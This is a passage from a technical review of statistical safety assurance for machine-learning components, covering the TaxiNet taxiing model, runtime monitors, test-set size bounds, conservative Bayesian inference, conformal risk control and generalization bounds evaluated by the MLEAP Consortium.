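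The first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and should continue straight. The probability that a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right is 0.27. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. The probability that another wrong estimate makes the controller turn right again, past the 35-degree limit, is 0.037. The probability of failing this way within two steps is their product, about 1 percent. Turning too far to the left is much less likely, because the network recognises a left-pointing aircraft 96 percent of the time and a right-pointing one only 52 percent.

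Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that uses the activity of the network's neurons to detect images the network is likely to misread. The guard rejected 18 percent of the images, and after each rejection the system took another image. Heading accuracy on the remaining images rose from 70 to 76 percent, and the chance of failing within two steps fell from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. The system stops after ten rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the chance that any given ten images are all rejected is about 3 in 100 million. But if poor light caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well.

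The Markov chain therefore has the same weakness as the binomial formula, because it represents where the aircraft is but not how dark it is. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change, and they call relaxing this assumption "a challenging but important task". They also treat errors in position and heading as independent, although darkness might cause both.

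The probabilities in the table are estimates from a finite number of images, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the result. The calculation was so slow that they had to limit it to a horizon of four steps. Even then, they had to leave out every kind of misreading that had not occurred in the data. Leaving these out made little difference in the one smaller case where they could compare the results.

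### Separate tables for light and dark

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, put the missing light back into the model. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a table for each. The network's heading estimates were right for 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps each, for an aircraft with at least a 90 percent chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight:

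| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 |

The pooled calculation redraws the lighting at every step, as if it could switch between day and night from one image to the next. Its result is ten times the true figure for an aircraft that taxies in daylight and little more than half the true figure for one that taxies in the dark. An operator who used the system only in daylight would need the figure in the first row and would have to explicitly exclude darkness from the operating domain.

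Even 0.030 is very high for 40 steps of taxiing. The model is coarse because a single wrong turn moves the aircraft a whole band sideways. Its results are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

Engineers may not know in advance in what order light and dark will come. Watson and colleagues prove a bound for this situation. Take some condition on where the aircraft is likely to be, and suppose that whenever it holds at the start of a stretch, bright or dark, it holds again at the end unless the system has failed. If the probability of failing within any one stretch is at most ε, then over k stretches in any order it is at most

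1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 0.01, the probability of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6 percent. This bound assumes the worst permitted case on every stretch, so the true probability may be well below it.

The method also applies to conditions other than light. For a simulated model racing car, Watson and colleagues made a table for each type of track section. The failure probability was 0.069 for four right-hand bends in a row and 0.338 for four left-hand bends, so a designer might restrict the car to clockwise circuits until the network improves.

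All of this needs data from every condition. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, consider a system that moves to a new environment. They give each probability in the model a range instead of a single value, and calculate the highest failure probability, β, that any values in those ranges could produce. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the chance, 1 − γ, that its true probabilities lie within the ranges. This lets them state, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. Wider ranges are more likely to cover the new environment but increase β. They tested the method on a synthetic task of following waypoints and on a simulated car climbing a hill, both much simpler than taxiing an aircraft.

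### Working backwards from the controller

A table of error rates requires a trained network, or at least a guess at how one will behave. A companion study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), derives requirements for TaxiNet from the controller and the aircraft alone, an analysis engineers could do in the architecture phase. The analysis first checks that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. It then allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and an algorithm works backwards from the failures to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to them.

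The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption. A network is safe in the model if and only if it keeps to this assumption. With three position bands, the model of controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 bands, the assumption has 301 states, and the calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The method also shows which errors are harmless in a given situation. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable because they make the controller turn left, the only safe command: "right, pointing right" (the correct estimate), "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". According to the published error rates, the network estimates both position and heading correctly in this situation 31 percent of the time, but gives an acceptable answer 74 percent of the time. When the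 aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, all nine estimates are acceptable for one step, because no single command can take it past a limit. An evaluation cost of 0 for acceptable answers and 1 for the rest would follow the hazard much more closely than accuracy does. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that Boeing is using these specifications to help work out requirements for the network.

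This derivation gives no error rate, unlike the binomial one. It requires the network never to give an unacceptable answer, and TaxiNet gives one 26 percent of the time in the situation just described. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propose using the assumption as a monitor while the aircraft is moving. The monitor uses only the network's estimates, since nobody on board knows the true position, and aborts the run as soon as the sequence of estimates violates the assumption. In their model, the monitored aircraft never left the taxiway or turned too far. This result holds however the errors cluster, because the analysis covered every possible sequence of errors.

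The monitor's drawback is that it interrupts runs. The probability that it has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With such a monitor, a limit on the network's error rate would mainly control how often the aircraft stops. Safety would depend on whether the aircraft can stop safely and how well the model describes its movement.

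## Empirical error: what a test set can show

Once developers have trained a network, they can measure its empirical error, the average evaluation cost over n labelled examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Under the zero-one cost, a sign detector that misses 100 signs in 1,000 images has an empirical error of 0.1, but its expected error may well be 0.09 or 0.11, because a different 1,000 images would have produced a different count. Statistics can bound the difference between the empirical and expected errors if developers fixed the model before they touched the test data, and if the test examples are independent and come from the operating distribution. If the examples come from another distribution, a larger test set does not solve the resulting problems.

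### Hoeffding's inequality

For any cost between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the empirical error is off by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof is short and depends on independence. For any positive number s,

P(R − R̂ > ε) ≤ e^(−sε) E[e^(s(R − R̂))]

If the examples are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one per example, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8n²) when the cost lies between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore e^(−sε + s²/8n). It is smallest at s = 4nε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The factor of 2 covers errors in the other direction.

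To keep the chance of a larger error below δ, developers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This formula gives the number of independent images, 26,393, that Pai requires for testing the airport sign detector. The tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between the limits of 0.124 and 0.1, and δ is 0.001. So n is ln 2,000 (7.601) divided by 2 × 0.012² (0.000288). Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images.

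Pai calls the figure pessimistic because the inequality holds for every distribution of costs. Pai also mentions an alternative, the normal approximation, which gives n ≈ z² p(1 − p)/ε², where z is 3.29 for a δ of 0.001. With a miss rate p of 0.1, about 6,800 images are enough.

The saving comes from assuming the miss rate, which the test is meant to measure. If the true rate is 0.124, the same tolerance requires about 8,200 images. The value of δ also becomes approximate, and the approximation is poor when errors are rare. A detector that misses one sign in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of missing none in a test of 1,000 images. The usual normal interval would then run from 0 to 0, wrongly implying that the detector never misses a sign.

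### The exact binomial limit

For the zero-one cost, the binomial distribution gives most of this saving without the approximation. If the model makes k errors in n independent trials, the upper limit p_U on its error rate is the solution of

Σ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, for i from 0 to k

A model with an error rate of p_U would do this well or better only with probability δ. For a two-sided interval, developers calculate a lower limit in the same way and use δ/2 for each limit.

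The sign detector needs only the upper limit, since it is not a problem if the detector is better than the test suggests. If developers accept a detector that misses at most 10 percent of test images, about 1,800 images are enough to ensure that one with a true miss rate above 0.124 has less than a 0.001 chance of being accepted. This calculation uses the whole gap between the two limits, while Pai kept half of it in reserve. A smaller test is also more likely to reject a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.09 would pass about 94 percent of the time with 1,800 images, and almost always with 26,393.

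When the required error rate is low, the choice of statistical method determines whether a network can pass the test. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs and colleagues want to show with 99.99 percent confidence that a network misses fewer than 0.2 percent of stop signs. Under the binomial calculation, the network passes if it misses fewer than 149 of their 100,000 stop sign images. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of nearly 0.7 percentage points to the observed error rate, so even a network that missed none would fail.

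### Tests without a single error

A component with error rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of making no errors in n independent trials. For this probability to be at most 5 percent, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials, 95% confidence | Error-free trials, 99.9% confidence | Time for the 95% test at one trial per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
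| 0.1 | 29 | 66 | 29 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 12 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 69,075 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 691,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 6.9 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 69 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 690 million | 34,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 6.9 billion | 340,000 years |

The sign detector must leave no more than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 14,978 separate encounters without a failure, or about 7,500 flights with two signs each. If the detector fails once, the number rises to about 23,700 encounters. A detector that just meets the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the error-free test, and one that is ten times better has a 74 percent chance. Developers therefore need a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing.

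### Rates that no test can reach

The bottom rows of the table show an old problem in software engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software because they require impractical amounts of testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, do not solve this problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the earlier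 paper.

Both 1993 papers are about conventional software, but the arithmetic depends only on the number of trials, so it also applies to neural networks. Standards do not fully account for it. Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, although according to another part of the standard, such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

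The best-known figures for cars come from a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses as its point of comparison. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer at all would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 expected fatalities.

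### Starting from prior knowledge

Zhao and colleagues reply that assessors seldom start from nothing. A car may have a simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers have verified by conventional means. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such knowledge without specifying a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test. For n miles without a fatality and a claim that the rate is below p, the result is

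confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In one example, the goal is a rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim is that the cars are at least as safe as humans. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the cars meet the goal reaches 95 percent confidence in the claim after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles.

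The result depends heavily on the prior belief. Before any driving, the confidence equals θ, so someone who began 95 percent sure of the goal would not need to test at all. The question is then whether anybody can justify starting with 90 percent confidence in a fatality rate of about one in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults, with some allowance for doubtful records. Nobody has such a record for learned components, so the argument is much stronger for a car with a separately verified safety subsystem.

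The method also requires many more miles after a failure. After one fatality, it takes 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, compared with 243 million in the classical calculation.

A car needs more test miles after a software update. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles and the manufacturer then retrains its network. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it has to drive 170 million, more than the original did, because the assessor has only a comparison with the old version and no direct confidence that the new one meets the goal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and counts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software.

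### Redundancy and harder tests

Another reply is to build the system from parts that engineers can test. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, and showing each channel's rate takes 2,995 error-free trials, which is feasible. But the channels may fail on the same difficult inputs. If the second fails in 1 percent of the cases where the first fails, the joint rate is 10⁻⁵, ten times higher than under independence. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low rates, since showing a joint rate below one in a million takes 3 million joint trials, and redundancy was supposed to avoid that much testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that separately developed versions improve reliability, but no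 agreement on how much.

A monitor that catches some of the network's errors is easier to assess, because the errors serve as test cases. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues suppose that a monitor detects 85 of about 200 misses. They can then conclude with 99.99 percent confidence that it detects at least 30 percent of all misses. This raises the permitted miss rate from 0.0015 to 0.0021, after an allowance for use outside the operating domain.

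Engineers can also make the test harder than real use. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which difficult conditions are common, then multiplies each cost by p(x)/q(x), where p is the operating distribution. The weighted average still estimates the expected error in operation. Dong and colleagues cite two sampling methods designed to make such estimates for learned models with less effort. One divides the data into groups and samples from each, and the other samples using signs that the model is likely to misclassify an input.

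Accelerated testing saves effort only on dangers that engineers have anticipated. Suppose difficult conditions make up 1 percent of operation and the overall error rate must stay below 10⁻⁴. If errors occur only in those conditions, engineers need only show an error rate below 0.01 there, which takes 299 error-free trials instead of 29,956. But if errors might also occur in ordinary conditions, engineers still have to test the other 99 percent of operation, which takes about as many trials as testing all of it.

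### Frames from the same video

Pai's 26,393 images have to be independent, but frames from one video are not. At 12 frames per encounter, that many images come from only about 2,200 encounters. Developers can still use Hoeffding's inequality if they average the misses within each encounter and treat the encounters as the independent examples. However, the tolerance then grows from 0.012 to 0.042, which is wider than the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. To restore the original tolerance, they need 26,393 encounters, or about 13,200 flights. This still assumes that two encounters at the same airport on the same afternoon are independent.

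In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extend conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether test outcomes are independent. Their model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In their baseline example, the assessor is 75 percent confident before testing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor suspects at all that failures cluster, a long series of successes first raises confidence in the claim and later lowers it. The successes might mean that the system is reliable, that the test cases were all easy, or that the checking software overlooked the failures.

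Confidence does not decline in this way if the system might be free of faults, but it still has a ceiling. For example, someone who is 70 percent sure that there are no faults, and gives a 10 percent chance to clustering, can never be more than 87.5 percent confident. Salako and Zhao do not expect software for self-driving cars to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. These results assume an extreme worst case, in which one success guarantees all the later ones. Still, they give assessors a reason to establish that their tests are independent and demanding before running millions of them.

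### Using a test set again

The confidence levels so far apply to a test set that developers use once. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a detector, all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, at least one version would pass 64 percent of the time. (Versions tested on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower.)

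If the team fixes all N versions before testing, it can add up their chances of being misjudged, which replaces ln(2/δ) in the sample-size formula with ln(2N/δ). Pai's 26,393 images then become about 36,800 for 20 versions and 50,400 for 1,000, a modest increase.

The test set must be far larger if each version of the model depends on earlier scores. Suppose a team sees ten scores, each rounded to one of 100 values, and adjusts the model after each one. There are 100¹⁰ possible sequences of scores, each of which might have led to a different final model, and covering them all takes about 186,000 images. This assumes that the team sees only the scores. If developers look at the images the model got wrong and collect similar ones for training, they can no longer count the possibilities in any useful way and need new test data.

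### Many requirements at once

A team that accepts a component only if it passes every test does not need to correct for the number of tests. A component that violates one of ten requirements has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that requirement, so its chance of being accepted is also at most 5 percent. But requiring a pass on every test makes the team more likely to reject good components. A component with a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 35 percent chance of passing them all.

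The team does need to correct for multiple tests if it keeps whatever passes. For example, it might test a detector in ten kinds of weather and restrict the operating domain to those in which the detector passed. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing an inadequate detector, a detector that is inadequate in all ten has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent by ten, so showing an error rate below 0.01 takes 528 error-free trials in each kind of weather instead of 299.

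### Wrong labels

Kläs and colleagues also calculate how wrong labels affect the stop-sign test. They assume the worst case, that every wrong label hides a real failure, so the true failure rate is at most the measured rate plus the rate of wrong labels. If 0.1 percent of labels are wrong, they account for half of the 0.2 percent limit. The network must then miss fewer than 64 signs in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149.

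Wrong labels can also make a good network fail the test. If 100 of the 100,000 images labelled as containing a stop sign have none, a perfect network will appear to have missed 100 signs. Developers can correct this with little work by having people re-examine every image on which the network and the label disagree. This check will not find the images on which both are wrong, which are the dangerous ones. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of wrong labels from how often several people agree on the same image, but people may also share a mistake, such as when leaves almost hide a sign. For a target of 10⁻⁵ or lower, wrong labels are likely to limit what the test can show more than the number of images does.

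### Conformal risk control

Developers use the methods above to evaluate a finished component. They can also use held-out data to choose a setting, such as the confidence threshold above which the component reports a sign. Lowering this threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing such a setting. Let λ measure how cautious the component is, with larger values meaning that it reports signs more readily. Developers run the model on n calibration examples, calculate the average cost R̂(λ) for each value of λ, and choose the smallest λ for which

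n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the limit on the expected cost and B is the highest cost a single example can have. If no λ qualifies, the rule selects the most cautious one. With 1,000 images of signs, a cost of 1 per miss and an α of 0.1, the rule selects the least cautious threshold at which the detector misses at most 99.

The rule assumes that the calibration examples and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Independent examples from one distribution meet this assumption. The cost must never rise as λ increases, and it must be at most α at the most cautious setting. The proof treats the next example as part of the calibration set. Since that example's cost is at most B, the rule's condition keeps the average cost over all n + 1 examples at or below α. Each example was equally likely to come last, so the expected cost of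 the next one is also at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut. The cost was the share of a polyp's pixels that the network missed, and the limit was 0.1. They calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the cost on the other 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Across the splits, the cost averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the measured cost was above 0.1 in about 45 percent of the splits, though part of the variation between splits comes from measuring on only 781 images.

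This does not contradict the theorem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the next input. It therefore holds on average across many developers who each calibrate once, but a safety requirement usually concerns one developer's calibrated component.

The guarantee also requires that cost never rise with caution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected cost can come arbitrarily close to B. They suggest replacing the cost at each setting with the highest cost at that setting or any more cautious one, which restores the guarantee but may force a very cautious choice. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to stability, roughly meaning that adding one example hardly changes the chosen setting, and extends the guarantee to other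 stable procedures. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to object detectors, which need two settings chosen one after the other.

### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a guarantee closer to what a safety requirement asks for. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the expected cost of the chosen setting is at most α. The calibration examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, but the cost may rise and fall with λ in any way. The procedure has four steps:

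1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, suppose that its expected cost is above α, and calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of so good a result if that were true. For the zero-one cost this comes from the binomial distribution.
3. Keep the settings whose p-values are low enough, with a correction for the number of settings tested.
4. Choose any of the settings that remain, for example the one with the fewest false alarms.

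With 1,000 images of signs, an α of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, a single threshold qualifies if the detector misses at most 84, compared with 99 under conformal risk control. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds, the limit falls to about 70. Developers can avoid this correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the least, and stopping at the first that does not qualify. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the sequence, which has a probability of at most δ.

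The method can enforce several limits at once by using the largest of a setting's p-values. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a classifier that could reject an image as unfamiliar or return a set of possible answers. They required it to reject at most 5 percent of ordinary images and to leave the right answer out of the set for at most 1 percent of the images it accepted. They set δ to 0.1 and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits, each with 8,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for checking. The classifier exceeded the limits in 10 percent of the splits, the most that δ allowed. It also rejected more than 99 percent of 10,000 images from a different collection.

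Neither method improves a weak detector. If no threshold keeps misses within the limit, Learn Then Test returns no threshold, and conformal risk control chooses the most cautious setting, which for a sign detector could mean an alert on every image. Low limits also still require many encounters. For the limit of 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000, conformal risk control needs at least 4,999 encounters, all without a failure, before it can choose a less cautious setting. A setting with twice the permitted failure rate would pass this test about 14 percent of the time. Learn Then Test with 95 percent confidence needs 14,978 encounters, the same number as the ordinary error-free test.

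## Bounds computed from training data

A model's error on its training images is weak evidence of safety by itself, which is a problem for a team that has used most of its labelled images for training. For example, a model could store every training image with its label and output "no sign" for any other image. It would have zero training error but miss every sign in new images.

The generalization gap is the expected error minus the training error. Pai estimates it by subtracting the training error from the test error, so a detector that misses 2 percent of signs in training and 10 percent in testing has an estimated gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap does not make a detector safe, since a detector that never reports a sign misses every sign in both training and use, and its gap is zero. But adding an upper bound on the gap to the training error gives an upper bound on the expected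 error.

Hoeffding's inequality cannot give this limit directly, because its proof requires that developers fix the model before seeing the data. Training picks one model out of an enormous number because it makes few errors on these images. Some models that do well on them are good detectors, but others only happen to fit the sample.

### Counting the candidate models

The way round this is to limit the gap for every model that training could have produced. Suppose there are |H| of them, forming a class H that the team fixed in advance. For any single one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the gap exceeds ε in either direction to 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one model in the class is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

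P(|R(f) − R̂(f)| > ε for some f in H) ≤ 2|H| e^(−2nε²)

If it happens to none of them, the gap is at most ε for whichever model training picks, however it does the picking. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ [ln |H| + ln(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

This is the same correction as for 20 versions of a detector tested on one test set, but with far more candidates. A network with a million 32-bit weights can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so ln |H| is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. With the airport sign detector's tolerance of 0.012 and δ of 0.001, the team would need 22.2 million / 0.000288, or about 77 billion independent images. Testing a fixed model on fresh images requires 26,393. Each additional bit in the weights adds about 2,400 images to the requirement, and each additional weight adds about 77,000.

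Pai cites the union bound, the name for adding up the probabilities in this way, but the paper's formula has no term for the number of models. Pai suggests that the procedure can determine the size of both the training set and the test set. It works for the test set, where there is only one candidate model. For training data the formula lacks the necessary term ln |H|, so 26,393 images guarantee nothing about the gap between empirical and expected error for a million-weight network. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) gives the same formula for test data only. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis carried out that study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

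Fewer examples are enough if the model makes no training errors. A model with error rate ε has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ of making no errors on n examples, which is less than e^(−nε). Summing this bound over the models in the class H and requiring the total to be at most δ gives n ≥ [ln |H| + ln(1/δ)] / ε. To show with 95 percent confidence that the component fails to confirm at most 2 signs in 10,000, a team with a million-weight network would need about 111 billion error-free training encounters, compared with 14,978 in a separate test.

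### VC dimension

Counting weights exaggerates the number of candidates, because many settings of the weights give the same answers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted patterns of answers instead. The VC dimension of a family of models is the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, a rule that reports a sign whenever an image is brighter than an adjustable threshold can give either answer for one image. With two images of different brightness, it can't report a sign in the darker one without also reporting one in the brighter one, so its VC dimension is 1. Straight lines that divide points on a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

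A family with VC dimension d can produce at most (en/d)^d patterns of answers on n inputs, where n is at least d. This is far fewer than the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns once n is much larger than d. One common form of the resulting bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√( 8 [d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)] / n )

Unlike the counting argument, the VC bound covers infinite families of rules, but its constants are worse. A linear rule on ten measurements has a VC dimension of 11, and the bound requires nearly 10 million examples to reach the sign detector's tolerance. The counting argument, applied to the rule's eleven 32-bit weights, requires about 870,000.

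According to the MLEAP Consortium, a neural network's VC dimension grows roughly with the number of layers times the number of weights. If the VC dimension is taken to equal that product, a ten-layer network with a million weights has a VC dimension of 10 million and would need about 8.5 trillion images. The theory has to cover every distribution of inputs and every way of training, including the worst, so it doesn't account for a training method's tendency to find good models.

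A refinement called Rademacher complexity measures how well the family can fit random labels on the actual inputs. Large networks can fit random labels very well, so the refinement helps little. The resulting bound is usually vacuous, meaning that it gives no new information, such as an error rate of at most 300 percent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes this as the common outcome for large models and adds that many PAC-Bayes bounds on a network's weights are also vacuous.

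### PAC-Bayes bounds

The counting argument charges the same price for every model in the class. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge less for models that the team marked as plausible beforehand. In the simplest version, the team gives each model f a weight P(f) before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. It then allots the share δP(f) of the permitted failure probability to model f. The same addition as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

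R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) )

Weighting all models equally gives the one-sided form of the finite-class bound. Halving a model's weight for each bit in its compressed description is more useful. A network with millions of parameters that compresses to 1,000 bits then has a bound no looser than if it had been chosen from 2^1,000 models. The team has to fix the compression method in advance, and no description may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.

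In the general version, training produces a distribution Q over models instead of a single one:

average R under Q ≤ average R̂ under Q + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from the prior distribution P. If a network still works after small random changes to its weights, Q can be broad, which keeps the divergence low. The bound then holds for a network that draws its weights at random each time, which is a drawback for certification because an aircraft would carry one fixed set of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) criticizes many published bounds for this reason.

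### From a bound to a hazard rate

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using such bounds in hazard analysis. Developers train a classifier, measure its error in controlled experiments and compute a generalization bound. If the bound is too high, they add data, especially difficult cases, and train again. Once the bound is low enough, safety engineers combine it with the hardware's failure probability, work out how likely the hazard is, and compare that with the tolerable hazard rate. Kaindl and Kramer prefer the bound to the measured error because it is the more cautious estimate.

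The direction of the argument is sound, and it would give learned software a failure probability with a mathematical basis, which conventional software lacks. However, adding hand-picked cases during the loop means that the training data no longer follow the operating distribution. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge this and call the procedure a heuristic use of statistics. Repeating the loop until a bound passes also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the team has to divide δ among the rounds. Allowing for ten rounds adds only about 8,000 images to the sign detector's total.

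The size of the bounds was a bigger obstacle. Kaindl and Kramer conceded that even one of the better bounds, based on compression, was orders of magnitude away from the measured error. They were somewhat encouraged that it ranked models similarly to the measured error, and suggested using bounds to choose between models for the time being. They also cited a large experimental comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which many bounds based on the size of the weights or on classification margins failed to predict which networks would generalize. Measures of sharpness, meaning how much the training error rises when the weights are disturbed, did best. A correct ranking can help a developer choose a network, but it doesn't provide a probability that a safety engineer could enter in a fault tree.

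In the same year, the aviation regulator EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean published a first joint report on design assurance for neural networks, which sorted bounds by whether they depend on the data, the training algorithm, both or neither. According to the MLEAP Consortium, the report presented bounds as a guarantee, with a stated probability, that the gap stays within a tolerance. It also advised developers to choose a model complex enough to fit the task but not so complex that its behaviour varies greatly with the training sample, and to measure errors on separate validation and test data. In later guidance, EASA asks applicants to provide quantifiable generalization guarantees and to check that the measured test results respect them.

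### What MLEAP measured

The MLEAP Consortium tried to produce such guarantees. It began with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It compared six networks with 0.6 million to 22 million weights. The cost function was cross-entropy, which is 2.3 for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

Before training, one PAC-Bayes bound on the gap, McAllester's, ranged from 4 for the smallest network to 28 for the largest, and a bound based on the norms of the weights reached 62,218. After training, when the consortium could replace cautious assumptions with actual values, McAllester's bound ranged from 1.2 to 4.9. The measured gap was at most 0.4 in properly trained networks. Even the lowest bound was thus about three times the largest measured gap, and the consortium judged all of them too high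 to show that a network would behave correctly on new data. (The PAC-Bayes theorems also require a cost with a maximum, and plain cross-entropy has none unless someone caps it.)

The consortium then redesigned a convolutional network to lower its bounds, cutting it to 424,810 weights:

| After training | Original network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound on the gap | 14.4 | 0.8 |
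| McAllester's bound on the gap | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Measured gap | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Cost on training data | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Cost on test data | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy on test data | 91% | 89% |

The best of these bounds improved by a factor of 18, but it was still 16 times the measured gap, and the network itself got worse. Another bound fell to 0.54, but its theorem assumes a convex cost, and the training cost of a neural network is not convex. The bounds were also a doubtful basis for design choices. Using them to choose among the fully connected networks would select the smallest, with five layers, while using the validation data would select one with eleven.

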